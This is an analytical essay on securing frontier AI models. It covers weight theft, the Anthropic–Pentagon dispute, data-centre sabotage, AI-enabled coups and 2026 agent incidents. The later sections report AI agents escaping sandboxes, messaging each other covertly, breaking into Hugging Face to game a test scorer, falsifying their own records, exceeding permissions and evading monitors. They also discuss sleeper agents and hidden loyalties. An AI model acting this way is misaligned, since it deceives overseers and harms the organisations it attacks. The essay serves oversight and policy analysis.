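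These cases show that Chinese agencies are interested and capable, but they don't prove that anyone has taken a leading model's weights. But a successful theft might never become public, because the victim may not know about it, and a victim who does know has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

### Keeping a model secret while people use it

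Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its secrets. He contrasted this with encryption, where engineers know after decades of trial and error that a computer can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. They have no such assurance about a model that answers millions of questions a day, and researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by querying it.

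A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that reaching RAND's highest security level would be "really hard." Recruiting and vetting staff is part of the difficulty. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Nevo replied that the strictest rules need to apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights. This answers much of Ball's objection, but somebody still has to vet those groups. An American government background check can take years, and by one count nearly half of the top AI researchers originally come from China, which could make many of them impossible to clear.

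Handing the model to a government wouldn't remove the risk of an insider stealing it. Edward Snowden took a huge number of files from the National Security Agency, which had more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company. The agency later began requiring two people to approve sensitive steps.

Nobody knows how likely a determined state is to succeed against the best defences. If its chance of stealing a model were 10% a year, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be about 41%. A developer that improves its models quickly could survive a theft, because a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones exist. But if a single stolen copy could destroy the world, as Yudkowsky believed in 2017, improving models quickly would not be enough protection.

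An encrypted backup with a split key protects against theft better than the other informal precautions. Extra decrypted copies and anonymous contributors make spying easier, and a bunker does not protect against remote hacking.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The best evidence about legal pressure comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The department had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

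That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He thought mass surveillance had become possible in ways that existing law did not foresee. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

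On 24 February 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's partners. Hegseth said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and essential to the military.

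Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence.

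The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts and two laws

The department had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

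The department's explanation had also changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not see, change or stop a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. Lin found no real basis for this fear either, partly because the department tests each new model before using it.

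The appeals court in Washington was much more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic had asked it to review the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

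On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but thought they made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

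| Measure | What it was meant to do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | end all government use of Claude | Lin ruled that it was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | end all their business with Anthropic | Lin ruled that no law allowed it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | keep Claude out of national security systems | Lin struck it down |
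| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | keep Claude out of the department's purchases | in force after the Washington ruling |
| Defense Production Act | compel supply without the two restrictions | Hegseth threatened it but chose designation |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had stretched a law about hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

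The department hasn't softened its position. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic's models were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), because a supplier to weapons makers can't refuse to let them develop weapons. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in the department's defence in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that the military faces uncertainty if an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason for the department to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes office software for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

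### How much Anthropic's resistance proves

Anthropic kept both restrictions and gave up its defence business. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars, although no court has established the amount. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A company that depended mainly on military contracts could not have refused so easily.

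The government's haste and public statements also made Lin's decision easier. Trump and Hegseth announced their conclusions on social media, in insulting language, before anyone had written the official justification. The department then produced its reasons in one business day and the designation in two. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which an agency spent six weeks reconsidering a decision and the Supreme Court accepted the result. A developer would find it harder to beat a government that took more time and kept its motives private.

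Anthropic's refusal of new terms also didn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. The company's restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. A developer can withhold its next model, but it must rely on the customer to follow the terms for a model already installed on a classified network.

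Nobody tried to take the weights of Anthropic's models. The procurement laws let the department refuse to buy from the company, but they give it no right to own or run the models. The Defense Production Act might go further. The president could plausibly use its power to compel contracts to demand the version of Claude that Anthropic already sells, without the two restrictions. It is less clear that he could make the staff train a Claude that never refuses, because that would be a new product.

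A president might also ignore these laws and send in officials. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no such power, and the owners got their mills back. Eight weeks, or even the 27 days Anthropic waited for its first court order, would be too long to protect an AI model, because officials could copy a file the size of Mistral Large 4 in an afternoon. No judge could be certain afterwards that they had deleted it.

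Splitting the key among people in several countries may also give the developer's lawyers time to reach a judge if officials seize a store of encrypted weights. The running site would still hold decrypted weights, so staff would need to shut it down before the officials got in. If the judge rules against the developer, the keyholders should comply, because a company that asks the courts for protection should also accept their rulings.

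### Moving abroad

Moving abroad would not have helped Anthropic much. Lin noted that the law behind one of the designations omits the usual protections for contractors, presumably because Congress expected it to apply mostly to foreign enemies, who lack due process rights. Anthropic won in California by relying on its constitutional rights. A company that had moved abroad might have weaker rights in an American court, and the government could more easily describe it as a foreign threat.

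The company would also still need American chips. The US government restricts exports of the most advanced ones and claims authority over many that foreign factories make with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. Close allies can generally buy them now. But if the US government were angry enough to drive a developer out, it could also block chip exports to that developer.

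Exporting the weights might also require a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration abandoned it that May, before companies had to comply. A future government could bring it back within a few weeks, and an engineer who then carried the weights out of the country on a drive might be committing a crime.

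Building a new site would take years, even if the developer had every licence it needed. Harris and Harris found that many essential parts of a data centre were on back order for several years, and that some came only from Chinese manufacturers. A team in a hurry would have to rent space in an existing centre, whose owner may be an American cloud company subject to orders from the American government.

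Other governments do want these companies. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials had prepared proposals to attract Anthropic, including a bigger London office and a second stock-market listing. These proposals concerned investment and would not have put the weights beyond the US government's reach. Britain also has its own powers over companies. In 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted cloud data, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British users. China's intelligence law goes further and requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work.

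Yudkowsky's plan to relocate is therefore plausible mainly if the developer sets up abroad before a crisis. A developer that already has staff, chips and a lawful business in two friendly countries is harder for either country to close than one that moves during a crisis, but it has to obey both governments from the start.

### How easily someone could disable a data centre

Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists for their account of physical security. In November 2024 they also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the soldiers estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's head of security told the team that the repair would take at least six months, and perhaps a year.

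From this, the paper concludes that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for over six months. This comparison overstates the damage, because the chips would still be there when the power or cooling came back. If the facility's equipment stays useful for five years, six idle months waste about a tenth of its value, or $200 million. That is still thousands of times the cost of the attack, and in a close race the lost time could matter more than the money.

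The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come from one soldier's estimate and one manager's spontaneous answer, and nobody carried out the attack. The authors responsibly blacked out the method and the component at their sources' request, but this means outsiders can't check the claim. They also want the government to spend heavily on secure data centres, which could give them a reason to exaggerate the threat. However, they say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, a point they would be unlikely to emphasise if they were exaggerating.

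Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, and a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers. These controllers work even when the server is off, and they have privileged access to the rest of the machine. A state that tampered with them in the factory could sabotage a site without sending anyone near it, so guards would not help. Having sites on three continents might not help either, because they could all contain the same controllers.

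Harris and Harris don't think anyone can build an impenetrable site. They want defences good enough to reveal who carried out an attack, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. A private company can pay for cameras and thicker walls, but it has to depend on a government to threaten retaliation.

In wartime an attacker may strike openly. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged an Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon divides each region into separate groups of data centres so that customers' services can keep running if one group fails. The attacks disabled two of the three groups in the Emirates, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Backups within a region are good protection against a fire, but a war could damage all of them at once.

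Individuals have also threatened AI companies' staff. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a threat against employees. In April 2026, police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Neither incident involved a foreign state. Ordinary security guards can do a lot against such people, but Sutskever had a much stronger opponent in mind when he talked of a bunker.

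### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

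The argument starts from the fear that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore not wait for it to finish. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, if nothing else worked, bomb its data centres. Since every major power knows this, none should expect to get away with a sudden bid for dominance. The proposed ways to keep these threats from turning into a general war are to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

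Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, and a rival may not know which training run it has to stop. It may be too late if the rival waits for proof, but a rival that acts on a guess may bomb a nuclear power over a minor improvement in AI.

The threat of sabotage is also weaker than the threat of nuclear retaliation, which would destroy the attacker's cities. Sabotage delays a project but leaves it with its researchers and perhaps its weights, so a leader who expects to win the race by a wide margin might accept the risk. He would also have strong reason to bury or scatter his data centres, which would make them harder to sabotage and frighten his rivals more.

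Keeping backups may increase a developer's risk of attack. If a rival state believes that bombing one data centre will stop the project for a year, it can wait and watch. If it knows that the team has copies and spare chips in four countries, it may attack earlier, attack all four sites, or go after the researchers. Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario has the same problem.

National security specialists told Harris and Harris of a worse possibility, that China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finished the work. A backup would let the laboratory restore damaged weights, but China would already have a copy.

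An encrypted backup outside the war zone is the informal precaution most likely to work against a physical attack, and a developer can arrange it without anyone's permission. But a developer that loses its only large data centre can't resume training without new chips, and during a war the government would probably decide who got them.

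## Whether outsiders are the main danger

Offshore copies, split keys and guarded sites keep an AI system in its developer's hands. These measures make people safer only if the developer's leaders can be trusted and the system does what they tell it. A 2025 study explains how a company's leaders could use AI to seize power. No such coup has happened, but in 2026 AI systems repeatedly got out of their developers' control during tests and training.

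### How a few people could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the concern, also raised by Bostrom, that a leader with advanced AI would need the cooperation of far fewer people. It considers AI systems that outperform the best human experts at the work a coup requires, such as weapons design, planning and hacking, and describes three ways they could help someone seize power.

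The AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Forethought imagines an army that hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The makers have trained the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but given them no clear rule for when the two conflict. In some cases the robots would carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse.

AI systems might also have a hidden loyalty. A chief executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army could buy systems that had passed every security test but would still side with him in a coup. Nobody else at the company would have to know. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. This makes the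 hiding plausible, but the loyalty would also have to survive several rounds of retraining and testing by people looking for it.

The third danger is exclusive access, where only a few executives or officials can use the most capable systems. They could have millions of copies working on weapons or political strategy, with no human staff who might warn anyone. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so hacking some of an army's robots might be enough. Exclusive access would also help a leader hide a secret loyalty from auditors who have only weaker systems.

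The study's argument is about future technology, so experiments cannot test most of it yet. But OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 supports its premise that staff have power because their company needs them. The staff defeated the board because the company could not run without them. If AI systems did most of their work, threatening to resign would give staff little power to reinstate a chief executive or to stop one.

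Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups and have several independent groups test whether the systems refuse. Auditors should search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Developers should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent parties access to the best systems. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought recommends avoiding a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

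A leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this, but replies that he couldn't remove all of them alone, and that he might never consider a coup if he saw no clear opportunity. The second reply is stronger, because safeguards that make a coup look hopeless at the start don't have to stop a determined plotter at the last moment.

### How secrecy helps a plotter

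Forethought warns that executives could demand exclusive access on grounds of security. Executives of a project that follows Yudkowsky's idea of closure, or RAND's stricter levels, would already have that reason available. At RAND's highest level for protecting research, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A hidden loyalty in an AI system might leave traces in the training data, the code and the test results, and perhaps only the leaders would be allowed to see all three.

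A remote site makes the danger from insiders worse. A researcher who lives there and can't bring in a phone has few people to tell if she finds something wrong, and most of them work for the person she suspects. Whoever commands the guards could use them to stop her from leaving, as well as to keep out spies.

Giving fewer people access makes theft less likely, but it also makes it less likely that someone will notice a hidden loyalty and report it, as the public would want. If each person with access had a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is over 99% with 500 people, but only about 18% with 20. The true figures are unknown, but cutting access lowers the chance of a report whatever they are.

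Splitting the key to the weights among several people stops a chief executive from taking the stored model, but an executive who can use the model at work doesn't need to take it. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against senior executives and covers versions of a model without the usual safeguards. Companies do run such versions. For example, OpenAI's tests in July used models that had been made less likely to refuse to help with hacking. A developer could require several people to approve each use of such a version, and keep records that no executive can erase.

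People who fear theft can reply that openness helps thieves, and that a foreign state with a stolen model would have all the abilities Forethought worries about. This is a strong objection to publishing weights, but a much weaker one to telling outsiders what a model can do, who uses it and for what, because that information doesn't give a thief a working model. Openness and security do conflict over audits for hidden loyalties, because auditors need to examine the model, data and code that a spy most wants.

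### Evaluators inside the company

The main attempt to satisfy both sides is to let vetted outsiders work on the premises. After the attack on Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove anything that wasn't already public. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the attack.

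METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators again had affected its judgement when it drafted and edited the report. This unusually candid admission shows the main weakness of access by invitation. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, and thought the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

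Even on these terms, the visit was useful. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR used AI to help it read about 1,300 records of the agents' work, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. A developer that believed OpenAI's explanation might have hidden its answer keys better without addressing the larger problem.

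Anthropic has since offered METR broader access. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, an agreement announced in October gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, hardware and internal systems. Anthropic employees may share information with them, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

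This exception protects a real secret, but it may also hide something evaluators need to know. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change to OpenAI's architecture that lets a model think for longer before it writes each token of its chain of thought. The company's monitors rely on this written reasoning, which may reveal less after the change. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may not realise how much the monitors miss. A company could let two or three vetted evaluators study the design on site and report only whether monitoring still works. This would add little to the risk of a leak, because many engineers already know the design.

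Three OpenAI safety researchers who worried about such designs lost their jobs around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had coordinated with METR and says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with the organisation. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But if a company alone decides which conversations with evaluators are allowed, its employees may tell evaluators less than the agreement permits.

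Later that month METR and Redwood reported on a separate pilot at OpenAI. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

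### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack began with a test that asked OpenAI's models to exploit flaws in software. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of it, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the summary in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the dates:

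| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | agents in training used an internal service as a message board and reached the internet | one team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance |
| 27 June | agents probed the internal network during a hacking test | on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
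| 4–7 July | heavy use by the agents made the service fail | staff rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing |
| 8 July | agents reached the internet again and set up a new board | no response |
| 11–13 July | agents broke into Hugging Face | no response |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent | asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
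| 19–20 July | agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | an alert led staff to the cause, and they stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The test ended about eight weeks after agents were first seen on the internet and nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

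The staff on call in June correctly worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network, but they had no rule that made stopping the normal response. Under OpenAI's later half-hour rule, they would have been expected to pause the test because the alarm was real, but only if the company had classed it as one of the most severe. In a hacking test, an agent that probes a network can easily look like it is doing its assigned task.

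OpenAI was not running its monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on these tests. The company estimates that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, early enough to act. However, it improved them using what it learned from the attack, so they may do less well against a new kind of misbehaviour.

The information also failed to reach the right people, even though the team that saw the message board in May and the leaders who handled the outage in July worked for the same company. OpenAI had not yet adopted anything like RAND's strictest compartments, and tighter secrecy would probably have made the connection harder to see. A developer with compartments needs at least one person who receives every team's reports of strange behaviour.

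The tasks were part of the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already worked out the expected answer, but they expected the scorer to check how they got it, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

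METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the cases it examined, though only on a small scale. If a more capable model did this thoroughly, investigators would have serious difficulty working out what it had done. A developer that can't contain its own system will also have more difficulty keeping thieves out. During the attack on OpenAI, the agents' changes to its systems on 19 July may have exposed some internal equipment to the internet.

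### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI needed several days to shut down the research model and its family. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family and locked the weights. Two days later it halted training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and on 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

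Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations because tests were wrongly configured. Some of this activity dated back to April, about three months before the public learned of it. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

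The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log every incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It resumed other research one type of work at a time, as each met stricter rules on isolation and monitoring, and prioritized safety research. The monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until smaller runs showed that the safeguards worked and the models behaved well, and restarted it on 28 August.

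Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, a research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started on the day of the incident. That is far better than the eight weeks that passed before July's shutdown, although a company that had been in the news for months would react quickly even without a new plan.

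The conditions for restarting also became stricter. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but its agents found another way out the next day. In September, it had teams of agents try to escape from the new environments before it allowed training to continue. They escaped and found previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for shutting models down. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company also moved training and testing to offline environments.

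This is a much better test than checking that one hole is closed. But OpenAI judged the result itself, and in the statement that The Tribune quotes, it said only that its agents had found no way to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from the monitors. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice only after the agent had used it.

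OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests found that the model tended to exceed its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, late September 2026). Customers didn't have the model yet, so the company had nothing to recall. But someone could still steal the model's weights, and the model could still misbehave inside the company.

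By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. No one has proved a theft of a leading model's weights. On this count a developer's own systems are the more frequent danger, and a plan that covers only spies and soldiers leaves them out. The count is weaker evidence of which danger is greater, because developers have records of what their agents did while a good spy leaves few traces, and because a single theft could do more harm than all the incidents of 2026.

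### When the fault is in the model

In July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt a service that its research model had damaged, which also erased the message board of the model's agents. They then ran the same model on the new version, and within about two days its agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. A backup of the machines did not help because the developer has to replace the faulty model as well as repair the damage.

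Restoring an earlier version of the model works only if that version is sound. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so no single moment separates a good version from a bad one. The first request for help on the message board dates from 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI understood what had happened. A developer that deleted its saved versions after two months would by then have had none from before the request.

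The fault may also come from training for a skill the developer wants. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages resulted from training that taught agents to work together. A version from before this training might not send such messages, but it would also lack a skill that OpenAI had spent time and computing power to develop.

A developer with 64 saved versions can find the last sound one in six tests, provided the fault never disappears once it has appeared. The developer tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the answer and repeats. Rare faults make this unreliable. If a version misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will miss the fault about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and a model that can detect the test could still pass.

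Extra copies can make an emergency worse. OpenAI overlooked one version for several days in its own data centres, where it had the right to switch off any machine. A team that had hidden copies in several countries to protect them from a government would have to find every one, and the people holding them might disagree that the model was dangerous. After the attack, OpenAI moved the affected versions into restricted storage, removed the other copies it could find and began to change the encryption keys. Encryption, which also gives backups the best protection against theft, helps here because a model that nobody can decrypt can't run.

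During a pause, a developer can use a sound older model for ordinary work and to investigate the newer one, which makes it easier to stop. Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct the July attack. A developer that wants a safe version to return to should store the model's standard instructions, surrounding software and monitors along with its weights, and test them together. The weights alone are not enough, even if the model has behaved well. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it joined the attack, with the usual protections switched off for the test. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make it over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the same test.
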